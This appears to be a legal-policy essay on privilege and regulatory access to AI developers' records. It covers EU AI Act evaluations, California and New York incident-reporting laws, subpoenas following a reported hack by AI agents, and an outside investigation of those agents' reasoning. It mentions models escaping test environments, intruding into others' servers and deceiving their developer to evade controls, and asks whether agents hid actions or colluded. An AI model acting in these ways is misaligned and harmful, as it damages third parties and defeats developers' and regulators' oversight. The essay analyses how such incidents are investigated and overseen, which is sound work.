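In *Sports Direct International Plc v The Financial Reporting Council* (2020), England's Court of Appeal held that an unprivileged document does not become privileged because someone attaches it to a privileged email. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, was investigating Grant Thornton's audit of the retailer Sports Direct and had demanded audit-related emails and attachments from the retailer. Sports Direct handed over about 2,000 documents and withheld 40, which were emails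 to or from its lawyers and their attachments. Some of the attachments were ordinary business documents, such as contracts between a subsidiary and another firm. In its statement on the judgment, the Financial Reporting Council (2020) noted that companies must hand over unprivileged attachments. By the same reasoning, an AI developer cannot withhold a test log from an English regulator just because an engineer emailed it to the legal department.

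Sports Direct claimed privilege over roughly 2 percent of what the regulator had asked for, while Jefferson's share was over 40 percent by his lawyers' count. The comparison is rough, because the regulator requested selected emails while the agents searched a whole office, and both figures reflect claims rather than rulings. But the gap is large enough to affect the argument. Rogers could assume that agents who read every paper in a congressional office would read some legislative ones, whereas an evaluator who reads a folder of test logs may see nothing privileged.

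Pre-disclosure claims also hold up an investigation less when a smaller share of the records is privileged. The FRC had about 2,000 documents while litigation over the other 40 continued until February 2020. In Jefferson's case, the courts at first kept investigators away from the undisputed papers too.

### Harm

Rogers considered the government's reading of the papers an injury in itself, regardless of what it did with them afterward. In *Weatherford v. Bursey* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court treated reading and use differently. That case concerned talks with a defense lawyer, which are closer to a company's legal memo than a congressman's papers are.

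Weatherford was an undercover agent in South Carolina. In March 1970 he, Bursey and two others vandalized a military draft office, and the police arrested him along with Bursey to protect his cover. Bursey and his lawyer then invited him to two meetings about the coming trial. Weatherford told the prosecutors nothing about what he heard there. He later testified against Bursey, but only about events before the meetings.

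After serving his sentence, Bursey sued. The appeals court held that a defendant must get a new trial whenever the prosecution knowingly arranged or permitted an intrusion on his talks with his lawyer. The Supreme Court reversed because the prosecutors had not learned the defense strategy, none of their evidence came from the meetings, and Weatherford had not attended them to spy. Without "a realistic possibility of injury" to Bursey or benefit to the state, the Court held, the state had not violated his right to counsel.

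The Court was deciding whether a state had violated the Constitution, the only ground on which it said it could disapprove of a state's investigative practice. It was not deciding what the common-law privilege requires or how to design a fair access procedure, so the ruling does not establish that a filter lawyer who reads a company's liability memo and tells nobody has done no harm. Weatherford also attended the defense meetings because Bursey asked him to, and refusing might have exposed him as an undercover agent. A filter team reads privileged records on purpose. Even if it has no interest in the company's legal strategy, it cannot sort the records without learning some of it.

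Justice Marshall, who dissented, doubted that a defendant could ever prove what an agent had passed on. He argued that an agent who sits in on defense meetings and reports nothing may still be telling the prosecutor that there are no surprises. A witness who knows the defense's plans can also adjust his testimony to meet them. The majority replied that courts should not assume prosecutors will lie. That does not quite answer him, because this kind of influence requires no lie. A government evaluator who reads in the memo that the lawyers are worried about one safeguard might test it next and report only the result. Perhaps even she could not say whether the memo had prompted the test.

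English law is closer to Rogers's view. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) argued that giving it Sports Direct's privileged emails would not infringe the privilege in the circumstances, or would infringe it only technically, because it was investigating the auditor and not Sports Direct. The High Court agreed, but the Court of Appeal did not. According to Legal Futures' *No special rules allowing regulators to override LPP*, Lady Justice Rose found no principle that disclosure to a regulator is sometimes harmless to privilege, and no support in earlier cases for treating some infringements as less serious than others. The FRC said the decision applies whether the privilege belongs to the auditor or to the company it audited. A regulator therefore cannot get around a company's privilege by demanding the company's legal advice from its auditor, which could matter to AI developers whose auditors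 keep copies of their files.

However, Rose's conclusion depended heavily on the wording of the regulations. They exempt anything that a person could withhold as privileged in the High Court, and she reasoned that Parliament would have written them differently if it had wanted a general exception for regulators. Mondaq's *UK Court of Appeal Finds That Privilege Affords Protection Against Regulators Requests* lists two exceptions to privilege that still apply after the decision, one for communications with a criminal purpose and one for statutes that remove the privilege. A British law on AI safety records could remove the privilege in this way.

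In the United States, a 2021 case about Harbor Healthcare, a Texas company, suggests that the government can also injure a company by keeping its privileged records. Agents searched Harbor's premises five times and took hundreds of boxes of paper and 3.59 terabytes of data, according to Greenberg Traurig's *5th Circuit Court of Appeals Sides with Company*. As the Fifth Circuit recounts, the company gave the filter team a list of its lawyers' names and tried repeatedly, without success, to meet the team's head about getting privileged documents back. The court sided with Harbor and rejected the government's long-held position that keeping copies of privileged records deprives no one of their rights. The decision is about keeping records, not who may read them first, so it does not go as far as the Rayburn ruling. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that only use by prosecutors counts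 as harm.

### What a reader remembers

The ruling's simplest premise, that agents remember what they read, is the one that applies to companies without change. An agent will remember a company's memo just as well as a congressman's letter. In the experiment by Wistrich and colleagues, even sitting judges failed to disregard a privileged conversation that they had themselves excluded. A reader who works for the other side in a likely lawsuit has more reason to remember the company's memo.

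Rogers drew a comparison with ordinary attorney-client privilege, noting that the Justice Department had given Jefferson less protection than it had sometimes given people whose privilege has no constitutional basis. In her example, the Fifth Circuit's *U.S. v. Search of Law Office, Residence* (2003), agents searched the office and home of Alan Brown, a criminal defense lawyer in San Antonio, and then let the privilege holder identify documents protected by attorney-client privilege. The chance to claim privilege before disclosure, which the D.C. Circuit required for congressional offices, was therefore close to what agents had already allowed at a law office.

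The example is weaker evidence that a company has a right to the same treatment. Agents usually have to look at papers to decide which to take, so they may already have seen some by the time the holder got a chance at the end of the search. A law office is also full of clients' secrets, so agents have a reason to be careful there that they may not see at an ordinary company. And Rogers cited the procedure as something the executive had "on occasion" allowed, not as something it was required to allow.

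Brown's case later showed how hard it is to object after the government has the documents. The district court ordered the government to return them, and the government appealed. The Fifth Circuit held that a court needs a substantial showing of irreparable harm to suppress evidence on equitable grounds before an indictment, according to Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Search of Law Office, Residence*. A developer that waits until investigators have read its memo may face the same test, so it would do better to settle the order of review before access begins.

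### When a researcher wants to disclose

Suppose a researcher believes her company is hiding how a model escaped from its test environment, and she wants to give a government evaluator everything she has, but the company objects. Under *Upjohn*, the company is the client even when a junior employee is the one talking to its lawyers, so she cannot waive the privilege on the company's behalf. She also usually cannot use the privilege to stop the company from giving prosecutors its lawyers' notes of her interview.

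Congressional aides are in a similar position, because their privilege derives from the member's. But Judge Henderson's worry about interviews with aides who report crimes applies less to a company, because so much of what its employees know is unprivileged. The researcher can tell the evaluator what the model did and which safeguards failed, even if she has told the company's lawyers the same things. Privilege becomes an issue if she hands over the liability memo or repeats the lawyers' advice.

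Her freedom to talk about facts may be less useful in practice. In *Upjohn*, the government complained that the people it wanted to question were scattered around the world and that the company had forbidden employees to answer questions it considered irrelevant. The U.S. Supreme Court still held that the government had not shown enough to obtain the lawyers' notes. It also declined to decide whether the privilege covers interviews with former employees, who were seven of the 86 people interviewed, though Chief Justice Burger would have held that it does. The question is likely to come up with AI developers because their researchers often change companies.

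Whether the researcher may take documents with her, and whether the company may punish her for it, depends on her contract and on whistleblower statutes, not on privilege law. But an access procedure should cover records that arrive this way, because the company has had no chance to review them. The evaluator could stop reading at the first sign of legal advice, seal the record and notify the company. But if only a few people had the memo, the notice might reveal who sent it. It may be safer to give the sealed record to a neutral reviewer, who can ask the company for its privilege claims over a whole category of documents without revealing which one the evaluator received.

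### Pre-disclosure claims without a constitutional basis

A defender of pre-disclosure claims can concede that most of the Rayburn premises do not hold for a company. The D.C. Circuit thought the Constitution left it no choice, but there are other reasons to let the privilege holder make its claims before others read the records. It is unfair for one side in a likely lawsuit to read the other side's legal advice, and employees will be less candid with company lawyers if they expect the government to read what they say.

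At least one appeals court has ruled on grounds that don't depend on a legislator being involved. In October 2019, the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia and neighboring states, held that a filter team's review of a law firm's seized records infringed the privilege of the firm's clients. It ordered the lower court to appoint a special master, according to Arnold & Porter's *Fifth Circuit Amplifies Questions Surrounding Government’s Handling of Privileged Information* (2021). It also suggested that the executive branch may have been doing the courts' job by deciding what was privileged, an objection that a company could raise as easily as a congressman.

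The support is limited. The Fourth Circuit did not say that courts must always use a special master, and McGuireWoods found in 2012 that most courts allowed privilege review by government lawyers who were screened from the prosecutors. In a footnote to a 2024 decision, the Fifth Circuit noted that some of the judges had "serious concerns" about government filter teams, but the panel considered the issue outside the dispute before it.

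In *Upjohn*, the government said that companies would consult lawyers even without the privilege, because they fear liability. The Court replied that their internal investigations would be shallower, and the argument from candor also depends on this prediction. It seems likely, but the Court cited no data, and it was considering disclosure to the tax authorities, not to a reader screened off from investigators. An engineer who fears that her words will reach a prosecutor may worry much less about a judge or a filter lawyer in another office reading them.

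How much people hold back also depends on whether they can avoid the outsider. In *Weatherford*, the U.S. Supreme Court thought informers would inhibit defendants less than hidden microphones would, because a defendant can keep other people out of the room. Outsiders are harder to avoid when a developer gives evaluators direct access to its systems. If an evaluator can search the company's messages, engineers may stop using them to write to its lawyers.

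Fairness matters on the investigator's side too, because delay after an incident can put other people at risk. Rogers did not have to weigh that risk when she decided whether the search violated the Clause, because the privilege was absolute, but a rule based on fairness and candor has to account for it.

Even so, these reasons are good enough to make letting a company claim privilege before disclosure the default in a statute, an agency's rules or an access agreement, and a judge designing a search protocol could adopt the same approach. They justify letting the company withhold its lawyers' advice while it hands over the test logs immediately. They do not entitle a developer to block a warrant, delay unprivileged safety data, or resist a statute that clearly orders a different procedure. Unlike the Rayburn ruling, they also leave room for emergencies. If a model were still at large, a statute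 could send the disputed report straight to a neutral reviewer, or even to a government engineer with no part in any enforcement case, and let the company argue about privilege afterwards.

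## How governments can obtain AI developers' records

The FBI read Jefferson's papers before he could object. An AI developer could face the same problem, depending mainly on whether the legal power a government uses lets the developer review each record before an official sees it.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can request documents from companies that supply general-purpose AI models (Article 91) and evaluate the models themselves (Article 92). In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to file safety reports. State attorneys general and the FTC use investigative powers that also apply to other businesses.

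| Power | What the government gets | Does the developer review it first? |
|---|---|---|
| EU document request (Article 91) | Documents and written answers | Yes |
| EU evaluation through an API (Article 92) | The model's responses | There is little to review |
| EU evaluation with internal access (Article 92) | Code, weights, perhaps internal systems | Only if the conditions of access allow it |
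| SB 53 and RAISE Act filings | Reports that the developer writes | Yes |
| State subpoena or FTC demand to the developer | Documents, data, testimony | Yes |
| Demand to an outside evaluator | The evaluator's copies | Only if the evaluator gives it the chance |
| Employee's report under SB 53 | Whatever the employee hands over | No |
| Testing by agreement | Whatever the agreement covers | Depends on the agreement |
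| Search warrant | Seized records and devices | Only if the search protocol allows it |

An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which outside software sends a model questions and receives its answers.

The demands that American officials sent to developers after the Hugging Face hack all let the company review its records before handing them over. With a warrant, the government can see privileged records before the company has a chance to withhold them (the Rayburn problem). Otherwise, this problem arises mainly in EU evaluations with internal access and when the government gets records from an employee or an outside evaluator.

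### Document requests in the EU

The European Commission's powers under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act have applied since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's pages on the two articles. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for the documentation that the Act already requires it to draw up, or for any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The company then supplies the information itself or through its lawyers, who could first remove privileged records, such as a liability memo kept in an incident folder.

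The article does not specify how the company should record what it withholds. But it makes the company fully responsible if its lawyers supply incomplete information, and the request must mention the possible fines. A developer that leaves out the security firm's report without comment therefore takes a risk, even if its privilege claim is sound. It would be safer to send a short log like the one the Alabama subpoena requires, so that the Commission knows the company is claiming privilege.

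According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, may evaluate a model when the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. A developer that claims privilege over too many records may therefore give the Commission grounds for an evaluation, which would leave the company much less control over what officials see. The prospect of an evaluation probably deters excessive claims better than the fines do, because the Commission does not have to prove that the company did anything wrong.

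### Evaluations with employee-level access

The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Article 92 provides for access through APIs, other technical means and source code, with the details left to implementing rules. The Commission adopted these on July 20, 2026, and they took effect on August 10.

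Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators' access may cover source code, the model's weights (numerical parameters that determine how it responds) and the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may also inspect and change the system's state while they interact with the model. Their access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider," but it must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. The developer must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation.

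Read literally, this power covers examining a model, not a liability memo. A developer could reasonably object if evaluators used it to browse the legal department's email. But AI companies do not always keep their models and records separate. Engineers may discuss an incident in code comments, or keep lawyers' questions in the same thread as test results. Some staff may use the model as an assistant that can search company documents. An evaluator with an ordinary employee's account could ask that assistant what went wrong in July and get a summary of the memo without looking for legal advice.

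The Rayburn search is only partly comparable. The FBI agents had to read every paper in the office, but an evaluator testing whether a model can write malware may never need to open a document. The risk of exposing privileged records is greater when the Commission is checking compliance, because it may want to know what the company's staff knew and when. API access alone carries almost no risk unless the model can search company files.

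The regulation does not separate the people who evaluate a model from those who may propose a fine, so the evaluators are not a filter team. A request for evaluation access also restarts the five-year limitation period for fines, so the rules treat an evaluation as a step in an investigation. The Commission may appoint outside experts, and it must consider their ties to AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. These experts must keep sensitive information confidential but available to the Commission, so using them would not prevent the Commission from getting the liability memo if they came across it.

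The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access to the model, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. A developer that could see the evaluators' questions would learn what they were worried about, and might adjust the model before they finished. But the logs may also be the only evidence that an evaluator opened a privileged record, and without them the developer may never know there was anything to object to.

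A developer can try to preserve a record of what evaluators open in two ways. The provision covers access to the model, so the developer can argue that it may keep logging access to its document stores. It can also propose that a third party keep the logs sealed until the evaluation ends. That would protect the evaluators' questions, and the regulation seems to allow it, because the Commission may disable logging only "to the extent necessary."

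The regulation also provides for real-time information sharing through APIs or similar means, and the Commission defines the method and duration. Nobody can review a live feed record by record, so the developer would have to keep privileged material out of any system the feed draws on. Before deciding, the Commission may invite the developer to propose another method, and a developer with legal material in that system should probably propose one.

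### What the confidentiality rules cover

Article 9 of the regulation covers business secrets and other confidential information in documents that the Commission has obtained for formal proceedings that could lead to a fine. The Commission can require a company to identify what it considers confidential, justify each claim, supply a redacted version and describe each redaction. This resembles a privilege log, but the company prepares it when the Commission already has the documents, and its purpose is to control who else sees them. Neither Article 8 nor Article 9 is a privilege procedure.

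If a company does not identify or justify its confidentiality claims as required, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has only one week to object before disclosure. Anyone who supplies documents voluntarily also agrees that the Commission may grant access to them under Article 8.

Article 8 gives a company facing a fine access to the Commission's file. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted, but they may not share its contents with their client. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold or redact a document if the likely harm outweighs the document's importance to the defense. If the file on one developer contains another developer's liability memo, the memo might well reach a competitor's lawyers, and the company that wrote it would have to object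 on grounds of harm rather than privilege.

Confidentiality does not protect the company from the Commission either. Under Article 8, the Commission can still disclose and use "information necessary to prove an infringement," whereas a valid privilege claim would keep the memo out of the case.

Article 9 may also leave early evaluations uncovered, because it applies to documents obtained for proceedings the Commission has opened, and the Commission can conduct evaluations before opening any. Material from those evaluations would presumably depend for protection on the AI Act's general confidentiality duty in Article 78, which the regulation expressly applies to outside experts. That duty, too, concerns what officials and experts do with information after they receive it.

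### What general EU law has to supply

The regulation contains no procedure for claiming legal privilege. A developer would have to show that general EU law protects legal advice during an AI Act evaluation, and find a way to claim that protection before an evaluator reads the record.

The developer has a good argument that the privilege applies. In competition cases, the EU courts have allowed companies to withhold independent lawyers' advice from the Commission's investigators, but not advice from in-house lawyers. The Commission can also investigate and impose fines in AI Act cases, so the same principle should probably apply. But even then, the privilege would probably not protect the liability memo if an in-house lawyer wrote it.

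In a competition inspection, officials examine documents at the company's premises, where its lawyers can object to a particular document before an official reads it. This procedure is harder to apply when an evaluator logs in remotely, because nobody from the company is present and the evaluator may open a privileged memo before anyone can object.

The Commission could solve much of this without new legislation. Its decision requesting access must specify the "technical means, tools, components, and conditions," and those conditions could protect privilege. They might require the developer to remove legal folders from the evaluator's account and switch off document search in any internal assistant, and require an evaluator who comes across legal advice to stop reading and set the record aside. The developer can ask for such terms if the AI Office chooses to hold a structured dialogue before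 requesting access. CMS, in *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), advised developers to engage early because the access powers in the March draft were so broad. The final text gives developers at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft, but by then the evaluators will have finished reading the records.

The Commission has a strong case against a wider screen. It asks for employee-level access partly to avoid depending on what a developer chooses to show it. If the developer could review every test log beforehand, it could leave out the awkward ones, and the evaluation would become another document request. A screen confined to the legal department's material should not materially impede an evaluation, although advance review of everything almost certainly would.

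### Incident filings in California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, which both laws define as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Both laws require the developer to write its own account and send it to a state office, which does not search the company's records.

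The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report includes the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

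The RAISE Act works the same way but sets a shorter deadline. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill containing the amended text, allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Governor Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

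Neither law lists privilege among the grounds for redaction. Developers may redact the documents they publish, such as their safety frameworks, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The last ground is a poor fit for privilege, because privilege usually lets a company withhold its lawyers' advice but does not require it to. The omission probably does little harm, because a law that does not mention privilege should leave it intact, and a developer has no reason to put legal advice in a public safety framework. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years, which preserves it in case an investigator later challenges a redaction.

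Privilege is more likely to cause problems with incident reports. A developer has to explain why an incident meets the statutory definition, which is partly a legal question, so its lawyers will probably help draft the explanation. The state is entitled to the finished report, but the lawyers' drafts and advice may be privileged. In New York, those drafts might also show when the company first had reason to believe that an incident had occurred, which starts the 72-hour reporting period. An official trying to prove that a report was late would therefore want them. A developer could reduce this conflict by having an engineer record the relevant facts and times in an ordinary document that it is willing to hand over.

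The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers certain events that cause death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's servers might fall outside the definition if it injured nobody and caused modest damage. For such incidents, a state may have to rely on subpoenas.

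California and New York exempt developers' incident reports from their public records laws, but California's attorney general or Office of Emergency Services may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The California official must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, but the statute does not mention privileged content. In New York, the office that receives the reports must consider passing them to the state attorney general. The attorney general in either state can sue for penalties, so a developer should draft each report as if its opponent in a lawsuit will read it.

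### The New York office

Reports under New York's RAISE Act go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) calls it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. The law firm Davis Polk says DIGIT will enforce some of the Act's provisions and the attorney general others. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

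The Act's reporting rules let DIGIT receive and review incident reports and share them with other agencies. Financial regulators commonly send examiners into the banks they supervise, but these rules do not describe visits to an AI developer's premises or searches of its systems. The office is also unlikely to have the staff for such visits soon, since it made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

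The office's reach could grow through another part of the Act. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office." If the office asked for internal incident reviews, the developer would still assemble the statement and could still claim privilege, but it might hesitate if a dispute could leave it without a valid statement and therefore unable to operate in New York. The office can make rules, and it could use one to let a company list a privileged record without supplying it and keep its statement valid while a neutral reviewer decides the claim.

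### Subpoenas after the Hugging Face hack

A company that receives a document request keeps considerable control over the order of review but may have little time to use it, as the investigations of the Hugging Face hack show. The Alabama Attorney General's Office issued OpenAI a subpoena with 16 requests on August 20, 2026, and set the deadline for September 14, 25 days later. Whoever compiles OpenAI's response must swear that the search was diligent and complete, that the company withheld records only on grounds of privilege, and that the log lists everything withheld. A careless log therefore puts the person who signs at risk, which should discourage hasty privilege claims and undisclosed omissions.

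Two of the technical instructions could expose legal advice even though OpenAI reviews everything first. The company must supply data fields for each document it produces, including the subject line of every email. If its lawyers black out the body of a message but forget the field, the state will still see a subject line such as "Our liability for the July intrusion". OpenAI must also produce databases in working form, with any keys and instructions the state needs to use them. These databases may well contain test results, agent transcripts and staff comments. The company has to remove any privileged comments before delivery, because afterwards the state can search the database freely, much as it could with direct access to a copy.

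The people who read these records are unlikely to be neutral. The Alabama Attorney General's Office accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" in the press release announcing its subpoena, three weeks before the documents were due (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was more guarded when he announced his own subpoena. He said that developers who fail to prevent cyberattacks by their models should be held legally accountable and that his office would determine whether that was the case here (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). His lawsuit of November 16 alleges that OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the hack, CalMatters reported.

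The FTC's inquiry is wider. Its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic concern possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that they cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC could use the answers to compare what the companies told customers about safety with what their staff knew. Lawyers often review marketing claims before publication, so the answers are likely to include many messages that mix legal and commercial advice.

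The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify, according to Curi. During testimony, a lawyer can claim privilege in seconds, before the executive reveals privileged information. If an investigator asks what the company's lawyers said about a safeguard, the executive's lawyer can object, and the executive does not answer unless a judge overrules the objection. The investigator can still ask what the safeguard did and when it failed.

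### Records in other hands

A developer can control the order of review only for its own files. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, named METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous behavior, as a third subject of the FTC's inquiry. Curi reported that the agency would later send demands to outside AI organizations. An evaluator that receives a demand searches its own files, and its lawyers will protect the evaluator's interests. They may not recognize a developer's privileged material, and they may have no duty to warn the developer before handing it over.

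A developer may not know which of its records an outside evaluator has. Duball wrote, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been the company's contact with METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, during reviews of the Hugging Face incident. A company in that position cannot easily list the records it would want to protect. Its contract with an evaluator should therefore require notice of any government demand and enough time to claim privilege before the evaluator responds. The evaluator should also keep an index of what it receives, so that the developer does not have to claim privilege over all of the evaluator's files.

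Businesses with no such contract hold some of the information. By the end of September, OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organizations that its models' misconduct had affected, according to Duball. An investigator can ask those organizations for their own logs and correspondence. The developer's privilege does not cover a victim's server logs, and the investigator may be able to learn from them what a model did without waiting for the developer to finish reviewing its own records.

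Governments can also get information from developers' employees. A California law bars frontier developers from making rules or contracts that prevent certain safety staff from giving information to the attorney general or a federal authority. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information reveals a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

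The researcher in the earlier example may well qualify. SB 53 does not settle whether "information" includes the liability memo, or what the attorney general's office should do if she sends the memo with her test logs. Because the attorney general would be the one to sue the company, the office should have someone outside the enforcement team open employee reports and set apparent legal advice aside.

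### Testing by agreement

Government evaluators in the United States and Britain have generally worked with developers by agreement, so the contract determines who reviews the material first. Unlike Representative William Jefferson, who had no say in how the FBI searched his office, a developer can negotiate the terms of a test or refuse them. If it signs an agreement that lets evaluators search its internal systems freely, a court will have less sympathy when it later complains that they read something privileged. That argument weakens if the developer needs the evaluator's approval to release a model or win a government contract, because its consent is then less free.

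Such an agreement should specify which model the evaluators may test, which internal systems their accounts can reach, who logs their activity, and what they must do if they open legal advice by accident. The developer will also want to know whether the evaluators can pass what they learn to an enforcement agency. A promise of confidentiality protects the developer much less if a prosecutor or regulator can demand the evaluators' notes, and the evaluators may not have the authority to rule that out.

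The simplest way to avoid most of these problems is to separate access to the model from access to documents. Evaluators would get direct access to the model and its technical environment, which hold little legal advice once the developer has disconnected document search. They would ask for incident reports, messages and internal reviews through a document request, and the developer would make any privilege claims before responding. The Commission could do much the same by pairing an Article 92 evaluation with an Article 91 request. Evaluators would depend on the developer to find the right documents, but their own tests would give them some way to notice when the documents did not match the model's behavior.

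## How auditors and incident investigators work inside a developer

An evaluator who works by agreement cannot force a developer to hand over anything. The developer can withhold a test log as easily as a liability memo, without claiming privilege for either. Privilege law therefore matters less here than under a subpoena, and what the evaluator sees depends mostly on the contract.

The best-documented contract terms come from the investigation OpenAI asked METR to conduct after the Hugging Face hack. METR employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked on it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

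### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and started work on its premises that evening. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and 6 and again on August 15 and 16. They published on August 26, four weeks after the agreement. By then the Alabama subpoena was six days old, and OpenAI's response was not due for almost three weeks. Access by agreement can be this fast partly because nobody has to argue in court about its scope.

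In this case OpenAI largely set the scope. It limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13 and gave reasons for both dates. The investigators' own evidence supported the end date, but checking the reason for the start date was out of scope. OpenAI and the investigators also agreed on seven questions, which covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. Six closely resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the other one.

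The agreement left out other questions from METR's post, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and how training had produced the behavior. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repair plans.

That last exclusion probably kept investigators from seeing much of the material that privilege would otherwise have protected. Lawyers usually take part in a company's response to an incident, so a liability memo or a report commissioned for litigation is most likely to be in the files about that response. Investigators with no reason to open those files are unlikely to come across legal advice. But the same exclusions covered ordinary engineering records about the safeguards, which a company could not normally withhold as privileged.

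The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its raw reasoning, the text a model generates as it works through a task. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, which OpenAI provided several times. They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too. Although the investigators worked on the company's premises, their access to records was more like a document request than direct access.

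OpenAI also chose which transcripts to provide. For the first two visits it supplied about 285, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted in a draft that the set was incomplete, and for the third visit OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196, found with a simpler search. To test the larger collection, the investigators drew 100 random messages from a separate log of what the agents had written and looked for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

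This check worked because two sets of technical records described the same events. An investigator has no second set of records to compare with a legal department's files. If the company says it has withheld only three memos, the investigator has to rely on a privilege log or on a neutral reviewer who can read the files.

### What OpenAI could remove from the report

The agreement let METR and Redwood describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public. OpenAI also limited direct quotation of raw reasoning to thirty snippets, for intellectual-property reasons. The investigators' private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others in the public version and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. Elsewhere, notes mark where OpenAI removed something, such as details of how it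 had trained and used the main model.

Wijk and colleagues state on the title page that, except where noted in the report, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." They call this a redaction summary statement. They first tried to agree with OpenAI on how to describe each redaction in the text, and the statement covers cases where they could not agree. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them mention it, they could still have warned readers of the removal on the title page.

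A reader can infer from the statement that three people who saw the unredacted version believe their conclusions do not depend on anything OpenAI secretly removed. OpenAI may still have removed a lot. The statement covers only what was important to answering the seven questions. Which manager approved a test, for example, might be irrelevant to how the agents reasoned but very relevant to a regulator deciding whether to sue. The statement also offers no assurance about records OpenAI never gave the investigators, because they cannot judge the importance of something they have not read.

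### Whether it set a good precedent

OpenAI brought in Wijk and colleagues while its own inquiry was still going on, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with them, and let them run the analysis on its models at high speed. They called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to the models.

In a footnote, they acknowledged that this arrangement put them under pressure, because METR depends on good relations with AI companies and they worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They wrote that this pressure affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stood by their substantive conclusions. They also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to comments from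 OpenAI.

Some readers were much more critical. In the comments on the report's post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one reader praised OpenAI for allowing the work but called it "way too narrowly scoped" and the team far too small. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse to invite the same people again. That commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence held by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that legislation should require this after sufficiently severe incidents. A third thought the report had real limits but was much better than having only the company's account.

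OpenAI controlled the scope, as the critics say, and Wijk and colleagues did not hide this. But the critics go too far when they claim the report was not independent in any sense. The investigators complained about incomplete data and got more of it, and they published the conditions that made the criticism possible. The admission about future access seems more troubling than the redactions, because a note or the summary statement can alert readers to a removed passage, but nothing shows them where the investigators softened a sentence or decided not to write one.

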